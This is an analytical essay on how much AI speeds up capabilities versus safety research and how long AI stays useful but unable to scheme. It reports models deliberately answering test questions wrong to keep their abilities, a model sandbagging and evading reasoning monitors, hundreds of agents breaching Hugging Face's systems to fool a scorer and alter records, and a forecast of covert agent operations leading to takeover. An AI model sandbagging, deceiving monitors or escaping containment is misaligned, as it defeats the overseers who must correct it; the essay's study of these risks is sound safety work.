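| What Anthropic or METR measured | Result | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Code produced per developer | 8 times as much as before coding agents | April to June 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their own output | 4 times as much (median) | March 2026 |
| Staff estimates of their working speed in informal polls | Up to 12 times as fast | October 2026 |
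| Improvement of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times as fast | Since October 2025 |

The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks the code figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. A commenter on Kwa's analysis of the figure explained why it is puzzling. Suppose developers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each useful piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even if coding took no time, they could produce only twice as much useful code. An eightfold increase means either that much of the new code is worth less than the old, or that developers have found ways to replace other work with code, for instance by testing ideas they would once have thought through first.

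Redwood Research favours the first explanation. It guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value. A reader of its blog objected more broadly to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, because having AI changes what work a company chooses to do. If a team has AI run fifty analyses that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share of the work goes up a great deal, but progress may hardly change.

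Surveys have other weaknesses. METR regards the informal polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought the company had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

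Even with a reliable survey, people disagree about how much a productivity gain speeds up progress. When staff reported a fourfold gain, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain of roughly 40-fold. In his response for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guessed that a fivefold gain would be enough, and he understood the AI Futures Project's model to imply about eightfold.

METR's result doesn't settle how productivity converts into research progress. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, Greenblatt's conversion implies that staff are about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic's conversion implies about 17 times, if progress rises as a fixed power of productivity. The polls fall between the two. So when a safety team reports that AI has made it four times as productive, nobody can say with much confidence how much faster its research is advancing.

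### Whether the acceleration could feed itself

The window will be much shorter if the speedup keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues found the feedback loop still too weak to sustain itself, but Chan and colleagues, more than 20 researchers including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, think newer systems are probably approaching the necessary strength. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

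Chan and colleagues estimate what could happen once AI has fully automated the research. They measure the quality of AI software by A, and in their model

growth rate of A = constant × A^0.39.

The exponent is the difference between two estimates from past AI research, one of how strongly extra research labour speeds up progress (1.40) and one of how quickly new improvements get harder to find (1.01). Better software provides more AI labour, so growth speeds up as long as the first number is larger. With these estimates, each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

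By the same numbers, the later a one-year window opened, the faster developers would get through it. They would take about ten months if it opened at the moment of full automation, about five months if it opened after another year's worth of progress at the initial pace, and just over two months if it opened after two years' worth.

These figures are very uncertain, and they leave out shortages of computing power and data. Growth speeds up only if the ratio of the two estimates is above one. Central estimates of that ratio for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, but for two of the areas the 90% credible interval extends below one, where progress would gradually slow down. The estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew rapidly in the years they cover and some of the apparent software gains may depend on that growth.

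Chan and colleagues expect that AI could speed up safety research too, but they don't estimate by how much. They want governments to decide whether and how to steer AI development, and they list alignment and safety research among the possible priorities. If companies don't have enough incentive to do this work, governments could offer tax breaks, computing power, prizes or a commitment to buy the results.

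By their calculation, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers if AI reached the level of human experts at today's running costs. OpenAI can generate around 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. The true number could be ten times higher or lower. At the central estimate, assigning 5% of that workforce to safety would provide a million researchers, far too many for anyone to supply with experiments or to check their work by hand.

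### Separate figures for safety research

The speedup ratio requires separate measurements for safety and capabilities research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tests, randomised trials and surveys that cover both, as well as company reports of headcount by team. It describes tests and surveys as the easiest places to start. For example, a company could ask its safety and pre-training researchers how many hours a week AI saves them on particular tasks. Headcount would be harder to interpret, because a safety team could shrink if AI took over some of its work or if the company lost interest in that work.

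Anthropic's three published measurements cover the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. None measures how much AI speeds up safety research. Chan and colleagues describe companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven.

Anthropic publishes the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Mint reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research and development, and about 12% of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

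In Gan's starting scenario, safety gets about 9% of the computing power used for research. Anthropic's figure of 6% is lower, but it covers only one week, and the share could be quite different in a week with a larger or smaller training run.

The 12% may be more informative, because it implies that AI-driven work accounts for about twice the share of computing use in safety research as in the rest of Anthropic's research. This fits the view that safety research needs relatively more labour and fewer large experiments. It doesn't show that AI speeds up safety research more, because AI's work there may be less useful or take people longer to check.

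Knowing the split helps show what changing it would achieve. If Anthropic doubled safety research's share of computing power from 6% to 12%, and Gan's exponent of one half applied to both kinds of research, safety research would go 41% faster. Other research would go only about 3% slower, because its share would fall from 94% to 88%. The speedup ratio would improve by a factor of nearly 1.5. Safety research may speed up less than this, especially if people have trouble keeping up with the results.

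Developers couldn't calculate the ratio even if they published everything they have, because nobody has an index for alignment like the one Anthropic has for capabilities. Anthropic can tell that its models improve 1.9 times as fast because its capabilities index goes back several years. The agents that trained ten known failures out of small models could use scores to measure their progress, but better scores on known failures may not help researchers learn whether a more capable system is scheming.

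A published ratio could also affect how developers behave. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that companies might take more risks if safety research seemed to be keeping up. That would be especially dangerous if the safety figure came from staff surveys or from the tasks that are easiest to score.

### What outsiders can check

In the public version of the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup could show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the following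 weeks.

His concern is reasonable, since information that helps outsiders estimate c could also help rivals increase it and shorten a leading developer's lead. But it means people outside Anthropic have to rely on METR's judgement, and METR says that both it and Anthropic's researchers are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

Companies also have reasons to skew their figures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that they might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A company preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic is, might instead want to appear to be moving fast. Chan and colleagues propose standardised reports to governments and outside auditors that would include how each company divides its research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI labour. Economists would need that breakdown to estimate how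 strong the feedback loop is.

Outside auditors would also have to rely on some records that AI produces. Around 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of their work each week for additional automated review, and people see about 50 of them. Claude models do much of the research and also rate how much of it Claude leads. As long as those models can't scheme effectively, the main danger is unintentional error, which auditors can look for by checking a sample of the ratings. A model that can scheme effectively could deliberately understate its contribution.

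## Tests of when AI becomes able to scheme

Researchers have tested several of the abilities that effective scheming would require, but nobody has found the level of capability at which it begins. This is partly because "able to scheme" can mean at least three things, and each would end the period when AI is both useful and trustworthy at a different time.

### Three possible end points

An AI reaches what we call the *planning point* when it can work out for itself that deceiving people would serve some goal, and can think of a way to deceive them. The plan may be clumsy, and the AI's developers may be able to read all of it.

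The scheming threshold requires more, because the AI must be able to mislead the tests its developers actually use.

An AI passes the *containment limit* when the safeguards around it could no longer prevent serious harm, even if its developers assumed it was scheming. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap uses a similar idea, "maximum controllable AI", in which control can fail because the AI becomes too capable for the safeguards or because the safeguards become too burdensome for the work they allow. A company could therefore reach the limit without any AI escaping, for instance if people had to check so much of an AI's work that using it no longer saved time.

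A developer who relies on an AI's good behaviour has to finish before the scheming threshold, while one who treats every AI as a possible schemer can continue up to the containment limit.

*What's the short timeline plan?* includes a requirement between these two: the first AI that significantly speeds up alignment research must not be "successfully scheming". An AI would meet this requirement if it could scheme but was not inclined to, or if it tried and failed.

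### Models can already plan simple deceptions

By late 2024, AI could plan ways to deceive its developers. Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI. In an interview with Wiblin in September 2025, he described an experiment his team had published about nine months earlier. Models taking a mathematics test learned that if they did too well, their developers would remove their mathematical ability. Many deliberately gave wrong answers, though nobody had told them to protect their abilities. In a typical case, a model that could answer all ten questions decided to get six wrong so that its low score would look believable.

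The models of 2024 couldn't do much alignment research. If the window closes once models can plan deceptions, it closed before they were useful enough, and the bet on automated alignment research has already failed. But Apollo could read these plans in the models' written reasoning, so the researchers learned from the deceptions instead of being misled by them. Hobbhahn sees this stage as the start of a valuable research period, because people can now study real examples of scheming that the models are not yet good at hiding.

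Apollo and OpenAI used that opportunity to train o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, not to break rules covertly. Its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%, and the improvement carried over to 26 test environments. Hobbhahn was only partly reassured, because these were simple covert actions, far from the long-term scheming he worries about, and the training didn't eliminate them. In some of the remaining cases, the model recognised that it was being tested and chose to go along with the test.

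### How much the tests still show

Hobbhahn's team measured test awareness by counting how often a model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment. Wiblin reports that in one experimental OpenAI model, the figure rose from 2% to about 20% during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The anti-scheming training raised it only from about 2% to about 4%.

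Apollo also checked whether this awareness changed behaviour. When it removed a model's thoughts about being in a test, the rate of scheming rose from 13% to 24%. When it inserted such thoughts, the rate fell by a quarter. Taken at face value, these figures mean the ordinary test detected only a little over half of the scheming that would have occurred if the model hadn't suspected a test. Such a test still provides evidence, but less than its score suggests. Models may therefore approach the scheming threshold gradually, with each generation's good behaviour providing somewhat weaker evidence than the last one's.

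The 20% figure could understate how often models recognise a test, because it counts only the cases where they mention it in writing. Hobbhahn's team also saw long stretches of reasoning in which o3 used ordinary words so oddly that Hobbhahn couldn't tell whether it was scheming.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is harder to monitor through its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in that reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the overall decrease in monitorability "substantial".

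*Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI tested Astra both normally and under pressure to evade its monitors. Under pressure, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without OpenAI's monitors noticing. It could also sometimes evade them when OpenAI asked it to commit certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding messages inside innocent-looking text, which suggests that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

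Undetected underperformance is a particular problem for developers who want to show that a model is safe by showing that it is incapable of scheming, the only method Redwood Research trusted in 2024. A model that can fail a test on purpose without anyone noticing could also fail a test of its ability to scheme. A low score would therefore no longer show that the model lacks this ability, though a high score would still show that it has it.

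Developers can also bring the scheming threshold closer by how they design a model. Astra uses a *looped transformer*, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so does more of its thinking without writing anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (*Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, 2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. For the same reason, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. If two models were equally good at research but only one reasoned in readable text, the other would be closer to the scheming threshold, and its developers would have lost part of the window without gaining any capability.

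### Ability and inclination

Most of OpenAI's worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, so they show the model's ability rather than its tendency to misbehave unprompted. The results on that tendency are more reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting security restrictions and staying within the limits of its task.

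However, the two kinds of result are not fully independent. If Astra had misbehaved as often as Sol, but the monitors had missed half of what they used to catch, the number of flags would also have halved. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's actions as well as its reasoning, so missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. But as models get better at evading monitors, a fall in detected misbehaviour becomes weaker evidence of a fall in actual misbehaviour.

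An incident in July 2026, two months before Astra's release, shows a gap between ability and inclination outside a deliberate test of scheming. AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

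Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly aimed to understand the automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing their work, rather than to steal the answers. The agents knew that the attack was outside their assigned task. They were also keen to alter the records of what they had done, but in the cases the researchers saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the scorer, never people.

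Whether this was scheming depends on whether a program counts as an overseer. The agents hid their actions while pursuing a goal OpenAI hadn't intended, but they hoped to deceive an automated scorer rather than a person. It was much more than an isolated case of reward hacking, since hundreds of agents cooperated for days. The investigation didn't cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

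In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra says she thinks the agents weren't trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been if they had wanted to fool human investigators. If she is right, people found out so much about the attack partly because the agents didn't care whether they did. A company that judged its agents' ability to deceive by how openly these agents behaved would underestimate it.

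The attack also complicates the order of the three end points. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but its safeguards failed even though the agents made little effort to deceive people. So a company with weak enough safeguards can reach the containment limit before the scheming threshold. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't run the test on machines with no internet connection. Better isolation would raise the containment limit without changing the AI, but it wouldn't make the AI's good behaviour more informative.

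A model could get a low overall risk rating, as Anthropic's mid-July models did, because it was unable to scheme, seemed unwilling to, or had strong safeguards around it. Only the first reason would show that the model was still below the scheming threshold.

### Whether usefulness comes first

The window exists only if AI reaches the usefulness threshold before the scheming threshold. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that current evidence mostly ruled out a version of the opposite case, in which AI becomes dangerous before it speeds up research much and developers are forced to pause early. He later defended this view in an online discussion that appears to date from late 2025.

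A commenter replied that this possibility was his best guess about what would happen, and that he didn't see how current evidence could count against it. Existing AI systems weren't dangerous, but he thought this was little evidence about whether a system that could even double the speed of the most important safety research would be dangerous.

Kwa answered that AI was improving at research skills such as software engineering and mathematics faster than its behaviour was getting worse or its ability to carry out covert sabotage was growing. He argued that serious danger would arrive before a twofold speedup only if misalignment and sabotage ability both jumped suddenly. No one had found a regular pattern of misalignment getting worse as capabilities improved.

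This is a better argument than pointing out that present systems are harmless, but comparing how fast the two abilities grow isn't enough without knowing how far each is from its threshold. If sabotage ability grows half as fast as research skill but has only a quarter as far to go, it will still reach its threshold in half the time. These distances are unknown because nobody knows how much sabotage ability would be dangerous.

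Kwa accepted that the evidence was incomplete. There were no good tests of alignment or research judgement, and developers might at any time switch to models whose reasoning people couldn't read. Another commenter said misalignment might come with creativity, in which case AI would reach the two thresholds at about the same time. Kwa said he would change his mind if research judgement stopped improving while misalignment got worse, meaning that AI misbehaved more often or more seriously, not just in more sophisticated ways.

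Events since then allow a partial check. METR's estimate that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast is close to the speedup they were debating, although it measures capabilities research, not safety research. Research judgement doesn't seem to have stalled, since Anthropic's newer models gave better suggestions than its older ones when a researcher had gone wrong. The evidence on misalignment is mixed. OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra less often than Sol, but Cotra considers the Hugging Face attack far more severe than any misalignment incident previously made public. She describes a leap in the scale of the agents' cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their deceptiveness compared with the cheating known six months earlier. That resembles the jump Kwa thought danger would require, though one incident doesn't establish a trend, and Astra came after the attack.

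Greenblatt and Larsen expect a smaller gap than Kwa does. In their roadmap, scheming becomes a serious concern at about a threefold labour speedup, which Greenblatt estimates would make overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. They would therefore start to worry somewhat before the twofold speedup that Kwa discussed. By METR's estimate, Anthropic may already have reached that point.

If they are right, there is almost no window in which AI is both useful and trustworthy, and most of the useful work has to come from AI that is able to scheme but can still be contained.

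Current evidence doesn't clearly show which view is correct, partly because the window opens at different times for different kinds of work. AI agents can already do a lot of alignment work when a test scores the results, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave two agents open-ended questions, graders rejected the agents' papers. The window seems to be open for scored work, although the tests that would justify trusting the agents are getting weaker. It may not have opened yet for conceptual research, and the AI that opens it will probably be more capable of scheming than today's models.

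### Turning a capability gap into years

The Epoch Capabilities Index offers a way to express the gap between the usefulness threshold and the scheming threshold as time. Epoch scales the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts the recent pace of the best models at about 15 points a year. At that pace, models would take about a year to cross a 15-point gap. For comparison, about 15 points separate o3 from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released 14 months later.

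Nobody has located any of the thresholds on this index, so the distances in the next table are invented. They show how much the choice of end point matters.

| Where the window closes | Distance from the usefulness threshold | Width at 15 points a year | Width at 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning point | 10 points below | None | None |
| Scheming threshold | 15 points above | 1 year | 1.9 years |
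| Containment limit | 25 points above | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

The last column uses Epoch AI's estimate of the pace before April 2024. The choice of pace matters because D excludes AI's help, which may already have contributed to the recent pace. But the older pace may be too slow. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning. If human researchers would have made those advances without AI's help, the faster pace is the right one for that part of the acceleration.

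A later analysis by Epoch AI, using data up to 1 September 2026, fits straight lines to the scores, which rise by 14 points a year for the leading reasoning models and 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At those rates, a gap of 15 points would take about 1.1 or 2.5 years to cross. The line for reasoning models may hide some recent acceleration. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 Pro in October 2025, the best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by about 18 points a year, or 1.4 times as fast. METR also found a speedup of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. But each score is uncertain by about three points in either direction, so much of this difference could be due to chance.

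Suppose AI has made the index rise 1.5 times as fast as it would have without AI. The unaided pace would then be 10 points a year instead of 15, and a 15-point gap would be 18 months wide. Developers would still cross it in 12 months at the present pace, and they could do the same amount of alignment work, because the extra width and the capabilities speedup cancel in the formula. Planning therefore requires only the size of the gap, the present pace and the alignment speedup. The unaided pace matters mainly for comparing estimates of D made at different times.

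The choice of measure also adds uncertainty. In 2024, the pace on Epoch's index nearly doubled, but growth in the length of tasks AI could complete, which METR measures, sped up by only 40%. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared four measures and found a break in the trend for the index and some of the others. None of these measures was designed to track covert sabotage. A new training method or a less readable model design could bring the scheming threshold five points closer without changing a model's score. At 15 points a year, developers would then have four months less before models reached it.

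Developers would also have trouble telling how far through the window they were. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. At 15 points a year, that interval covers about five months of progress. A company that wanted to pause nine months into a one-year window couldn't use the index to distinguish that point from the end of the window three months later.

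Few people have published an estimate of how long the trustworthy window lasts. The closest is Hobbhahn's, which Wiblin summarises as a research window of perhaps one to three years before models become too opaque to study effectively. Counting from the interview, that window would close between September 2026 and September 2028. It may be longer than the trustworthy window because it begins when people can first observe scheming, rather than when AI can do a large share of alignment research. The estimate is also in calendar time, at whatever pace AI advances.

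Others have guessed when the later limits will arrive. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, monitoring a model's written reasoning will very probably no longer serve the purpose companies now use it for. Cotra wrote in August 2026 that within about six months, the most advanced agents would probably be able to set up and sustain a covert operation inside an AI company. This could become a takeover if newer models joined the operation and helped hide it. Agents able to run such an operation would have to deceive the company's monitors, so they would probably have crossed the scheming threshold too.

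If AI became useful enough for alignment research in September 2026, Hobbhahn's estimate would leave a window of zero to two years, and Cotra's would leave about five months. If AI kept capabilities advancing 1.7 times faster than without it, two years would correspond to a width of 3.4 years, and five months to eight or nine months.
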